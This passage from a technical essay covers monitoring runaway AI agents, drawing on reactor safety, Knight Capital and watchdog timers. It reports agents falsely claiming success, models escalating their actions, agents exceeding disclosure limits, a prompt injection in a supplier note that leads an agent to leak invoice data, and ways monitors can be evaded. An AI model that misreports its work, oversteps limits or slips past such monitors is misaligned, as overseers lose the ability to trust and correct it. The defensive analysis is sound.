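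Calling the judge only when a cheap measure of progress stops improving also saves money. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes Trellis, a system that writes out mathematical proofs in rigorous detail. If too many cycles pass without a clean checkpoint while a serious objection to the proof is still open, Trellis calls an auditing model that can read the work but not edit it. The auditor studies the part that is stuck and either writes a recovery plan or asks the system to return to an earlier version. *CANDID* similarly uses a repetition rule to decide when to consult the model.

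### False reports of progress

A judge that reads the conversation also reads the agent's account of its own work. The agent may report that it has resolved three more discrepancies and is almost finished, whether or not this is true. Wu's "fail-plausible" incidents, in which errors turned into fluent but false text, show how convincing such an account can be.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim success on tasks they have failed. On a set of customer-service tasks, judges rated these runs as less likely to be failures than runs in which the agent admitted failure, although both groups had failed. No judge distinguished false claims of success from true ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even with a full specification of the task.

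The judge needs evidence that the agent didn't write. Showing it tool results and changes in the environment without the agent's commentary isn't enough, because a database entry that marks a task as complete is still the agent's own claim. The same study included AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents finish by writing to a database, without a closing message, and the judges failed there too. For the ledger, the judge could receive the entries before and after each round, with a list of those that still disagree, taken from a fresh comparison of the two sets of accounts.

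Some tests compare the final database with the correct one instead of using a judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that this avoids a judge's misses but cannot show where a run went wrong. The method also requires someone to know the correct final state in advance, which is normal in a test but rare in real work.

### The two ledger runs under a progress check

In run A, a judge reading the trajectory could recognise the loop at call 24, when the agent has read and formatted the same record twice with the same results. A repetition rule can also detect this, but the judge can consider why the agent is repeating itself, which helps distinguish a loop from legitimate polling.

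The judge's advantage is greater in run B. It could trace a discrepancy in round 7 to a correction the agent made in round 6, and conclude that the agent is repairing its own damage. A counter records only that round 7 had 5 writes, which might be normal for a large ledger. But the judge has to read both rounds together to make the connection. If it reads one round at a time, it finds valid corrections to real discrepancies and a true report from the agent that it has fixed all five.

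For that reason, the judge also needs the number of discrepancies still open. The harness could use this number alone, stopping the agent after 10 calls without a new low. In run A, the count cannot fall after call 20, so this rule stops the agent by call 30, after at most 10 wasted calls. In run B, suppose the count reaches its last low at the end of round 5. Round 6 takes 4 calls (a search and 3 writes) and round 7 takes 6, so the rule stops the agent at the end of round 7. By then the agent has made 8 runaway writes, compared with 15 under the control charts.

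This rule measures the direction of change, whereas the rules in *Research-Native by Construction* detect only whether something changed. In run A, those rules would produce a notice at about call 35 but never stop the agent, because it alternates between calls and never exactly repeats the previous one. In run B, they would do nothing, because every write changes the ledger.

The 10-call rule would also stop a healthy agent that read a dozen records before making its first correction. A harness could prevent this by calling a judge when the count stalls, as Trellis does, and letting the agent continue if the reading has a purpose. But an agent that hid each discrepancy behind a false balancing entry would keep the count falling, and the harness would never call the judge. To catch this, the judge has to inspect some entries even when the count is falling.

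## Effects that grow or accumulate

A judge must understand the task to tell whether the work is advancing. Safety engineers often avoid that requirement by measuring a system's effects on its surroundings. For example, an operator who sees a chemical reactor overheating can cool it before finding the cause. Applied to agents, this approach assumes that the danger lies in their effects, such as the records they change, the money they spend and the machines they start. A monitor should then track how fast these effects grow and how much they add up to, which it can do even when every action is new, sensible and accepted by the tool, as in run B.

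### Thermal runaway

Thermal runaway occurs when a chemical reactor produces heat faster than its cooling can remove it. Nikolai Semenov, a Soviet chemist, explained the mechanism in the 1920s. A reaction that gives off heat speeds up as it gets hotter, so its heat output rises roughly exponentially with temperature. Heat flow to the coolant rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant, so at high enough temperatures the cooling can't keep up.

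Suppose a vessel produces 1 kW of heat at 20 °C, the temperature of its coolant, and heat production doubles with every 10 °C rise. Normal cooling removes 0.3 kW for each degree the vessel is above 20 °C.

| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed, normal cooling | Heat removed, half the cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW |
| 30 °C | 2 kW | 3 kW | 1.5 kW |
| 40 °C | 4 kW | 6 kW | 3 kW |
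| 50 °C | 8 kW | 9 kW | 4.5 kW |
| 60 °C | 16 kW | 12 kW | 6 kW |

With normal cooling, the vessel settles at about 25 °C, where heat production and removal balance. If something briefly heats it to 50 °C, it cools down again, but above about 53 °C it cannot recover. With half the cooling, the vessel produces heat faster than it loses it at every temperature, so it heats until the reactants run out.

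### Warning before the limit

A temperature limit can't distinguish these two cases. At 45 °C, the vessel with normal cooling is on its way back to 25 °C, while the one with half the cooling is already running away. In 1986, Hub and Jones proposed a rule that uses the direction of change instead. Casson, Salzano and Maschio (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Thermal Stability Criteria of Hydrogen Peroxide*, give its two conditions, where T is the temperature of the reactor and Tⱼ that of the jacket around it:

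d²T/dt² > 0 and d(T − Tⱼ)/dt > 0

If both conditions hold, the reactor's warming is accelerating and the temperature gap between the reactor and its jacket is growing, so the heat is coming from the reaction rather than from outside. The rule needs two thermometers and no knowledge of the chemistry. In the example, a vessel loses half its cooling at 25 °C, and its warming slows at first. From about 31 °C the warming accelerates and the rule triggers, before an ordinary alarm set at 80 °C would.

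Casson and colleagues tried the rule on two grams of hydrogen peroxide solution held at 100 °C. It gave a warning at minute 46, six minutes before the temperature spiked.

Another criterion uses the divergence, which measures whether nearby states of a system spread apart or draw together. In the example, the divergence is positive wherever an extra degree increases heat production more than heat removal. With normal cooling this begins at 41 °C, below the 53 °C at which the vessel can no longer recover. The state of a real reactor also includes the concentrations of its chemicals, which are hard to measure continuously. Strozzi, Zaldívar and colleagues (1999), in *On-Line runaway detection in batch reactors using chaos theory techniques*, therefore reconstructed the state of simulated reactors from a series of temperature readings. *A general criterion to define runaway limits in chemical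 reactors* extends the criterion to several types of reactor and reaction, again using only temperature.

*Numerical and Experimental Comparison of On-Line Methods for Detection of Thermal Runaway* (Molga and Lewak, 2012) tested the divergence on a laboratory reactor in which water was gradually added to acetic anhydride. The divergence gave a warning after 1,000 seconds, and the temperature peaked at about 2,300 seconds. A neural network that predicted the temperature gave a warning only at about 2,000 seconds. However, Molga and Lewak report that both the divergence and the Hub and Jones rule very often raise false alarms in real equipment. To prevent false alarms, they required the divergence to stay above a small threshold for 30 seconds. Engineers have to find the threshold and the duration separately for each reactor.

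Nuclear engineers also use the rate of change. Many pressurised-water reactors shut down automatically, or trip, when power rises too quickly, as well as when it reaches a fixed level. The rate trip matters most at low power, because a sudden surge would have to raise power a long way to reach the fixed limit.

### The derivative rule in run B

For an agent, the running total of writes can take the place of temperature. The number of writes per round is then the total's rate of increase, and the change in that number from one round to the next is its acceleration. Work that arrives from outside corresponds to heat from the jacket. If new invoices arrived during run B, the monitor would have to subtract the corrections they required, but none do.

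Run B's writes per round rise from 2 to 3 in round 6 and to 5 in round 7. A single rise is a poor reason to stop a run, so a rule could require two in a row, much as Molga and Lewak required 30 seconds. That rule would fire at the end of round 7, after 18 writes, 8 of them runaway. The three control charts fire one round later, after 25 writes.

This advantage mostly disappears once healthy counts vary. If each count has a standard deviation of 1, the change between two independent rounds has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is as large as the rises the rule is meant to detect. Suppose the number of writes in a healthy round varies like the number of heads in four coin tosses, with the same mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1. The count never goes above 4, so a Shewhart chart with a limit of 5 never raises a false alarm. But about one round in 17 completes two rises in a row, such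 as 1, 2, 3, so a healthy run of 20 rounds would probably set off the derivative rule at least once. Requiring three rises reduces this to one round in 256, but the rule would then not fire on Run B until round 8, when the control charts fire too.

Casson and colleagues had the same trouble with the second derivative of temperature, and reduced the noise by fitting a curve through 21 readings at a time. Their instrument took a reading every hundredth of a second, so this took about a fifth of a second. A monitor that gets one count per round from an agent can't wait for 21 counts, because by round 26, run B would be making about 10,000 writes per round.

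A growth rule adds little to a control chart when the normal number of writes is known, but it is more useful when that number is unknown. An agent on a new kind of task might reasonably make 2 changes per round or 200, but in either case a count that grows by half each round doubles in less than two rounds. A monitor can measure that ratio without knowing the normal count. It still has to allow for the start of a task, when a healthy agent moves from reading to writing and its effects increase.

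### Growth from one task to the next

Counting writes does not show whether one batch is causing the next. Epidemiologists measure that kind of growth with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. For an agent, R can be the average number of new tasks that each task creates. If R is below 1, one original task leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) tasks, including itself, which is 2 tasks when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the expected number grows without limit. In Run B, every two corrections create about three new discrepancies, so R is about 1.5.

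A monitor can estimate R if the harness records what caused each task. In the ledger, the agent probably caused any new discrepancy that involves an entry it has just changed. The 2 corrections in round 5 lead to 3 discrepancies in round 6, so after a single round the first estimate of R is 3/2, or 1.5. In a healthy run, the number of writes may also rise from 2 to 3 by chance, but the discrepancies don't trace back to the agent's corrections, so R stays near 0. Recording causes removes much of the noise that makes the derivative rule unreliable, provided the harness can identify them.

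Some runs die out even when R is above 1. If half of all tasks create three new tasks and the other half create none, R is 1.5, but a chain that starts with one task still has a 62% chance of dying out by itself. A developer who ran such an agent three times would have about a one in four chance of seeing no escalation.

The same calculation applies when agents hand work to one another. Each agent may complete a normal number of tasks while the number of agents grows, so the monitor has to count tasks across the whole group. Finding where the activity began can also be slow. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 it took about a week after an attack on Hugging Face ended to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

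Retries can keep an overload going after the original fault has disappeared, which distributed systems engineers call a metastable failure. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A brief fault slows its replies, and every client that times out sends its request again. The service now receives 160 requests a second, so its replies stay slow and the clients keep resending after the fault has ended. It recovers only if new requests, each sent twice, fall below 50 a second, although it handled 80 before the fault.

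In both cases, repairing the trigger does not stop the failure. If someone reversed run B's first harmful correction in round 10, the agent's other corrections would keep creating discrepancies. A monitor that checks only for the original error would find nothing wrong, but one that tracks R, or the share of requests that are retries, could detect the loop that sustains the failure.

### Escalation that starts in the model

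In run B, the escalation comes from how ledger entries depend on one another. An agent may also escalate because of how its model chooses actions. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple 100-step tasks, with 10 trials per task. In one task, the model had to keep two randomly changing quantities near their targets. After each step, it received the new values and a reward that fell if either quantity was too high or too low.

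In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity close to its target but let the second run far above it. It added 15 to the second quantity at step 31, then 20, then 25, and the additions kept growing, with a few interruptions, to 325 at step 99. The quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target. Every reply was a valid pair of numbers, and the additions kept changing, so there would have been little for a repetition detector to match. The derivative rule would have fired at step 32, on the second rise. A limit on the distance from the target could have been triggered earlier, because the quantity was already 287 too high at step 28.

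Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to control. With two, some trials went well until the end, while others began well and then failed long before the conversation filled the context window. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly narrowed its focus in a task that rewarded balancing two goals. By step 11 it was putting all its effort into one goal, and it was still doing so at step 100. An explicit reminder to balance the goals improved results but did not prevent every failure.

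The cause is uncertain. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that a model may continue the pattern of its recent actions instead of following its instructions. For example, after adding 15, 20 and 25, it might add 30. They did not test this by examining the models' internals. *BioBlue* also presents selected failures without overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024. It shows that a model can escalate even when nothing in the task pushes it to, but does not estimate how often a current agent would.

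In another GPT-4o mini trial, the model began repeatedly adding 5 to one quantity at step 67, and the quantity rose from 32 above its target to 131 by the end. A growth rule would miss this because the additions stayed the same size while their sum kept rising.

### Limited commands with no limit on the total

MCAS, a control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, limited the size of each command but not the sum of its commands. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft might stall. Each command could move the horizontal tail by at most 2.5 degrees, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could issue another a few seconds after the pilots had countered the last one. Faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's redesigned version acts only once for each episode of high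 readings.

Permissions for agents can have the same gap. An agent that may transfer at most $500 at a time can move $100,000 in 200 transfers. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) explains why checking each action separately cannot prevent this. Suppose a user allows a scheduling agent to disclose at most ten free calendar slots. The call "share one more slot" is acceptable after two disclosures and forbidden after ten. A guard that receives only the call has the same information both times, so it must either block the acceptable call or allow the forbidden one.

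Pandey and colleagues tested this on a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. Their agent used the open model Qwen3-30B, and they ran it 60 times under each of three conditions.

| Guard | Runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the task's purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up what the agent has disclosed | 0 of 60 |

The cumulative guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. It also prevented every failure, which is unsurprising because it enforces the same limit that defines a failure. The 20 failures under the second guard are more informative, since that guard examined every action but made no measurable difference. An agent using Gemma-4 never broke the limit, even without a guard, so the need for one also depends on the model.

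A limit on a total is a safety property in Schneider's sense, because a run breaks it at an identifiable step. A monitor that keeps a record of earlier steps can therefore enforce it. Pandey and colleagues also describe violations that do not appear in the complete record of any single run. For example, a scheduling agent might offer one slot when a busy hour is for an ordinary meeting and a different slot when it is for a confidential interview. Either offer is proper by itself, but the difference between them reveals something the agent had no permission to disclose.

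A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will provably detect none of these violations. Nine language models judged an example action by action. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials, and the other objected in 3. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation every time. The ninth, Llama-4-Maverick, detected it in 17 of 30 trials, so a judge can miss a violation even when it has the right evidence.

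### Risk built from different kinds of action

A single total cannot represent a danger that comes from combining different actions. An agent may read a confidential file, write a summary and email it outside the company, and each step may be permitted. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, track this build-up with a state that has three parts:

- the most sensitive data the agent has read, from none to passwords and other credentials
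- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from reading files to sending data over a network
- whether its actions can be undone

The first two parts can only stay the same or rise, because an agent cannot undo reading a password. Twelve rules convert the state into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, reading credentials puts the agent at the elevated level, and an irreversible network request after that moves it to violated.

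SafetyDrift then treats the run as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, which means that a run can enter it but never leave. From past runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated that an agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of violation at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 74% chance of staying where it is. From elevated, the chance of violation at the next step is 7%. The chance that an agent at the mild level commits a violation within two steps is therefore

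0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.24

The same calculation over five steps gives about 46%. Over an unlimited number of steps it gives 100% from every level, so in this model every agent eventually commits a violation. This is a weak conclusion, because any process with a small constant chance of failure at each step fails eventually, and real agents finish their tasks and stop. The monitor therefore uses the chance of a violation over the next few steps and intervenes when it is too high.

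Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet across 40 simulated tasks. They call a level a point of no return if the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. Only some types of task have such points.

| Type of task | Runs with a violation | Chance of violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
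| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Below 5% |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | Below 5% |

On 72 runs set aside for testing, the monitor used a separate chain for each type of task. It caught 94.7% of the runs with violations, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. Showing the judge the three most recent actions raised both figures, to 57.9% and 47.1%.

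Task type may explain most of SafetyDrift's success. In the full set of 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raised false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). These figures almost match the monitor's, so the test provides little evidence that tracking the agent's risk level improves detection. A fairer test would use tasks of one type in which about half the runs stay safe.

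The labels are also uncertain. SafetyDrift tracks which tool the agent used but not what it sent, so an email counts as a violation even if the agent removed the confidential details first. That may partly explain why every communication run ended in a violation.

The state records how far an agent's effects reach but not how many there are. Writing to a file of internal data puts an agent at the mild level, and a hundred more such writes leave it there. In run B, the risk level would be the same after the hundredth correction as after the first.

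Risk can also build up while the agent does nothing. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that puts a pot on to boil and goes to fetch a parcel, but must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes. The danger depends on the elapsed time, so the monitor has to track the stove as well as the robot's actions. *ProbGuard* also estimates future risk with a Markov chain. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to about 16 seconds ahead at a setting that produced no false alarms. The DN42 agent needed similar monitoring because every server it left running added to the bill, even if the agent made no further calls.

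### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Many harnesses require a person to approve important actions, but the request normally shows only the next one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the reviewer sees no reason to refuse.

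Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger to supply the missing history. It records the agent's actual tool calls, not the agent's own account of them. Whenever the agent creates a file, the ledger links it to everything the agent used to make it. The approval screen repeats the user's original restriction word for word and gives the exact action, file and recipient. It also combines the action and its history in a single statement. In this case, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and if the record is incomplete, the screen shows the gap.

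In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restriction.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
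| The Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more evidence. The ledger and the full log contained the same facts, and the difference between their results might be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either one. In ordinary use, where violations are rare, reviewers may also start approving everything out of habit.

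The evidence is stronger for the record behind the screen. Hossain and colleagues tested the record as the basis for an automatic gate that blocked violations and any action it could not trace. With an agent using Llama-3.1-8B, the gate reduced the runs with unauthorised effects from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It detected only 16 without its memory of earlier steps, and 51 with part of the event record missing.

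A similar record would help someone reviewing run B by linking each discrepancy to the correction that caused it. An ordinary request in round 7 would describe five valid corrections. With the record attached, the reviewer would also see that all five repair damage the agent caused in round 6.

### Effects that are hard to count or compare

The number of calls an agent makes is often a poor measure of their effects. Deleting a database and correcting one entry can each take a single call, and one email to a mailing list may reach 10,000 people. A monitor can capture some of these differences by counting the rows, recipients or dollars each call affects, which many tools report in their replies.

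Different kinds of effect have no common unit. An operator could convert them all into money, using the cost of reversing each one. If a wrong entry costs $2 to reverse, run B has done $16 of damage by the end of round 7. This method fails for effects that cannot be reversed, such as an email that discloses a secret. A single budget also lets the agent use all of it on one kind of effect, much as the models in *BioBlue* pursued one goal and neglected the other. Separate limits for entries, payments and emails prevent this, though an agent that stays just below every limit may still do a lot of harm. SafetyDrift avoids a common unit by ranking combinations of effects, but it ignores the number of effects.

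If an agent changes a ledger entry and then changes it back, it has made two writes with no net effect. A monitor can account for such reversals by tracking both the net change and the number of writes. If it tracked only the net change, it would miss an agent that switched the same entry back and forth a thousand times, and if it tracked only the writes, it would penalise an agent for undoing its own mistake. Other effects, such as a customer's loss of trust, may not appear in any record the monitor can read.

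Monitoring effects can miss a loop even when the effects are easy to count. In Run A, the agent repeatedly reads and formats one record without changing anything, so its only growing effect is a bill that rises by $0.05 per call. An effects monitor would let the run continue until it reached a spending limit, long after a repetition rule had detected the loop.

Large effects can also be legitimate. An agent moving a ledger to new software may properly rewrite 10,000 entries, far more than the 107 writes in the first 12 rounds of run B. The limit on a total therefore has to come from the task. If an independent check had found 12 discrepancies in the ledger before run B began, the agent's 13th correction, at the end of round 6, would already need an explanation.

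## Protective systems that do not depend on the agent

Most of the monitors described so far run inside the agent's harness, so one fault in the harness can disable all of them. Safety engineers assume that any control system will eventually fail, so they add a separate, simpler device to prevent harm when it does. This device has its own sensor and its own limit, and it forces the equipment into a safe state when that limit is exceeded.

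Many domestic water heaters contain such a device. The thermostat normally switches the heating element off at the chosen temperature. If the thermostat sticks, the water keeps getting hotter until a separate cut-out, with its own temperature sensor, disconnects the element. The power then stays off until someone presses a reset button. The cut-out responds the same way however the thermostat failed, so its designer did not have to predict the fault.

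### Layers of protection

IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industries, calls the industrial version of the cut-out a safety instrumented system. It consists of a sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a final element, such as a valve, that acts. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) sums up the sequence as "detect – think – do". An email that reports high pressure covers only the first step, so it protects nobody unless a reader decides what to do and acts.

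This system is one of several layers of protection in a plant. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces the standard's diagram of these layers. The right-hand column below adds a rough equivalent for the ledger agent.

| Layer | In a plant | For the ledger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Process design | The vessel is too small to hold a dangerous quantity | The agent can read the ledger but not change it |
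| Basic control | A controller keeps the temperature steady | The harness runs the agent and counts its steps |
| Alarms and supervision | An operator responds to an alarm | A person responds to a monitor |
| Prevention | A safety instrumented system shuts off the feed | The database refuses further writes |
| Mitigation | A fire and gas system limits the damage | A backup restores the ledger |
| Emergency response | The plant, then the community, responds | The company warns its auditors and customers |

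HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that even a high-integrity protective system does not replace measures such as inherent safety, which means removing the hazard itself. Run B could not happen to an agent with read-only access, so an operator should ask whether the agent needs write access before deciding how to limit it.

The Health and Safety Laboratory counts a layer as independent protection only if it meets three conditions. The layer must share nothing important with the other layers or with the initiating event, it must be able to prevent the unsafe state on its own, and its owner must be able to prove both with documents.

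A protective device needs a sensor separate from the controller's. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant in which LLM agents do the work of the operators. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, and a protective device acts at 4.0 bar. In one scenario, the controller's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, so the controller closes the gas vent, and the real pressure would be 4.2 bar by the time the reading returned to 3.0. A protective device with its own accurate sensor acts before then. If it shared the faulty sensor, it would not act until the real pressure reached 5.2 bar.

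The same applies to a monitor that relies on an agent's reports or on the harness's log. If the harness fails to log some of the writes, a control chart based on that log will show a healthy run, even if its statistics are sound. The database can instead count the writes as it makes them.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Engineers describe a protective layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed. HSE uses this measure for systems that rarely have to act, and a failure rate per hour for those that act often or continuously.

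Suppose the ledger agent runs away 10 times a year. The harness's ceiling fails on 1 in 10 of these occasions, the person who receives the monitor's alerts misses 1 in 10, and the database limit fails on 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three layers fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

With 10 runaway runs a year, one would get past all three layers about once in 1,000 years.

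Now suppose all three layers take their settings from one configuration service, and a faulty update leaves every limit blank 1% of the time. The chance of total failure becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

With the shared cause, a runaway gets through about once in 10 years, a hundred times as often as without it. Making the database limit ten times as reliable would lower the total chance of a runaway getting through only from 1.01% to 1.00%, so the operator has to remove the shared cause.

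Duplicate parts can fail together from the same cause. Two sensors that each fail on 1% of demands would both fail on 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but two sensors of the same model, installed by the same technician, can have the same defect. Engineers account for this with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its duplicate. If beta is 10%, both sensors fail on about 1 in 1,000 demands. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reports beta factors that a project for the petroleum industry drew from operating experience. An operator running an agent with two monitors would probably have to measure their beta factor.

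To reduce common-cause failures, HSE recommends using different technologies, separate power and other utilities, separate maintenance and testing, and physical distance. A second language model that checks the first meets few of these conditions, especially if it is the same model. A counter in the database differs more from the agent because it uses no language model.

The probability of failure also depends on how often someone tests the device. Suppose a database limit silently breaks once in ten years on average. With yearly tests, each fault lasts about six months before anyone finds it, so the limit doesn't work about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4%. Wu's 67 empty checks, which passed for months, were hidden faults of this kind.

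### Watchdogs

Small computers in cars and machines often have a separate timer called a watchdog. Working software sends it a signal at regular intervals. If the signal doesn't come, the watchdog takes a preset action, usually a restart. An external watchdog can do this even when the system has stopped responding, according to documentation from the Linux project CentOS.

A simple watchdog timer catches software that freezes, but it misses software stuck in a short loop that includes the instruction to reset the timer. A windowed watchdog also rejects resets that come too early, so it can catch some of these loops.

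AUTOSAR, a partnership of car manufacturers and suppliers, publishes standards for vehicle software. An early version of AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* included alive supervision, which checks that a program reports the expected number of times in each period. In 2010, AUTOSAR added deadline supervision, which checks the time between two points in the program, and logical supervision, which checks that the program's steps run in a permitted order.

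A developer could apply all of these checks to the ledger agent, with the harness sending a signal after each call. Suppose every call takes two seconds.

| Check | Rule for the ledger agent | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Simple timer | A signal at least every 10 seconds | The harness freezes |
| Windowed timer | A signal every 1 to 10 seconds | The harness sends calls far too fast |
| Alive supervision | Between 20 and 40 calls a minute | The agent slows to a few calls a minute |
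| Deadline supervision | A reply within 5 seconds of each call | The database stops answering |
| Logical supervision | The agent reads a record before it formats or changes it | The agent changes a record it has not read |

Run A passes every check. The agent makes 30 calls a minute, each reply arrives on time, and the agent formats each record after reading it, which is a permitted order. Run B also passes, as long as the agent reads each entry before correcting it or the search returns the entry's contents. A watchdog normally checks that a program is still working at the right pace, and a runaway agent meets that condition.

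The result changes if the signal marks progress instead of activity. Suppose the harness resets the watchdog only when the agent completes a round and begins a new search, and the watchdog acts after 20 seconds without a reset. A healthy round of three calls takes 6 seconds. In run A, the agent never begins another search, so the watchdog acts by call 30. In run B, the search and 10 writes in round 9 would take 22 seconds, so the watchdog acts during that round. The timer is still simple, but its usefulness now depends on someone having identified a step that a looping agent will not reach. It would also stop a healthy agent that needed 25 seconds to read the records for one difficult correction.

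### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The case of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, shows what can happen when software sends valid orders and no separate system is there to stop it. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the events of 1 August 2012 in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router, a program with no AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

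Knight had updated the router in the preceding days, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares bought or sold for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the count to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The new software reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old function started without its stopping condition.

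Knight's server received 212 customer orders and sent millions of smaller ones in about 45 minutes. These resulted in 4 million trades in 397 million shares, or about 19,000 trades for each customer order. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. Knight lost more than $460 million.

An internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 emails, which included the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

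Knight also had limits, but none could block the orders. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic control. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, which would have passed $2 million in about one second if they had built up evenly. A cap on order prices did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

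Senior staff could see the positions growing on the firm's main risk monitor. But the monitor recorded trades only after they happened, sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

The SEC found that Knight needed controls at the last point before orders left for the market. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault quickly. A firm-wide exposure limit connected to the router would have stopped the orders without anyone needing to understand the cause.

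Knight's staff tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well and made the problem worse. Knight's technicians had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not check whether it could block bad orders from any source. It paid $12 million to settle the 2013 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule requiring controls to block such orders.

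### Circuit breakers in markets and agent economies

A stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The breaker responds to the combined result of everyone's trades, so it can stop a collapse even if no trader has broken a rule. It would be a poor defence against a fault like Knight's, because Knight bought some shares and sold others, which could leave the index fairly steady.

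*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade services. The breakers would respond to signs such as a rapid rise in transactions, one group taking an unusual share of the resources, or a burst of newly created tools. A mild response would raise the cost of transactions or limit the rate of requests from the fastest agents. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity across the market. Full operation would resume only after the problem had been analysed, classified and, if necessary, contained.

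Graduated responses have a practical advantage over a single emergency stop. A rise in transactions may be ordinary growth, and slowing the busiest agents while someone investigates is less disruptive than closing the market. But Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds and did not test the circuit breakers. A new market of agents would also lack the long price records that exchanges can use to choose a limit.

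Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that their layers of defence will be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. This is hard to achieve when many agents are copies of one model, because the copies may all misread the same message at the same time, and any checkers based on that model may misread it too.

### OperAItor's eleven interlocks

In *OperAItor*, an agent operates a plant under the kind of protection that IEC 61511 describes. The agent can change a controller's target within a set range, change the rate of production, start a spare pump or request certain other operations. Eight controllers then adjust the valves and heaters. Eleven interlocks, which are automatic devices, override commands from both the agent and the controllers when a measurement crosses a limit. The agent cannot switch the interlocks off, change their limits or bypass their commands.

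Each interlock latches, so it stays active after the measurement returns to normal. It clears only on an explicit request, and only after the measurement has moved back inside the limit by some margin. Three of the eleven interlocks illustrate these margins.

| Measurement | Interlock acts at | Reset possible at |
|---|---|---|
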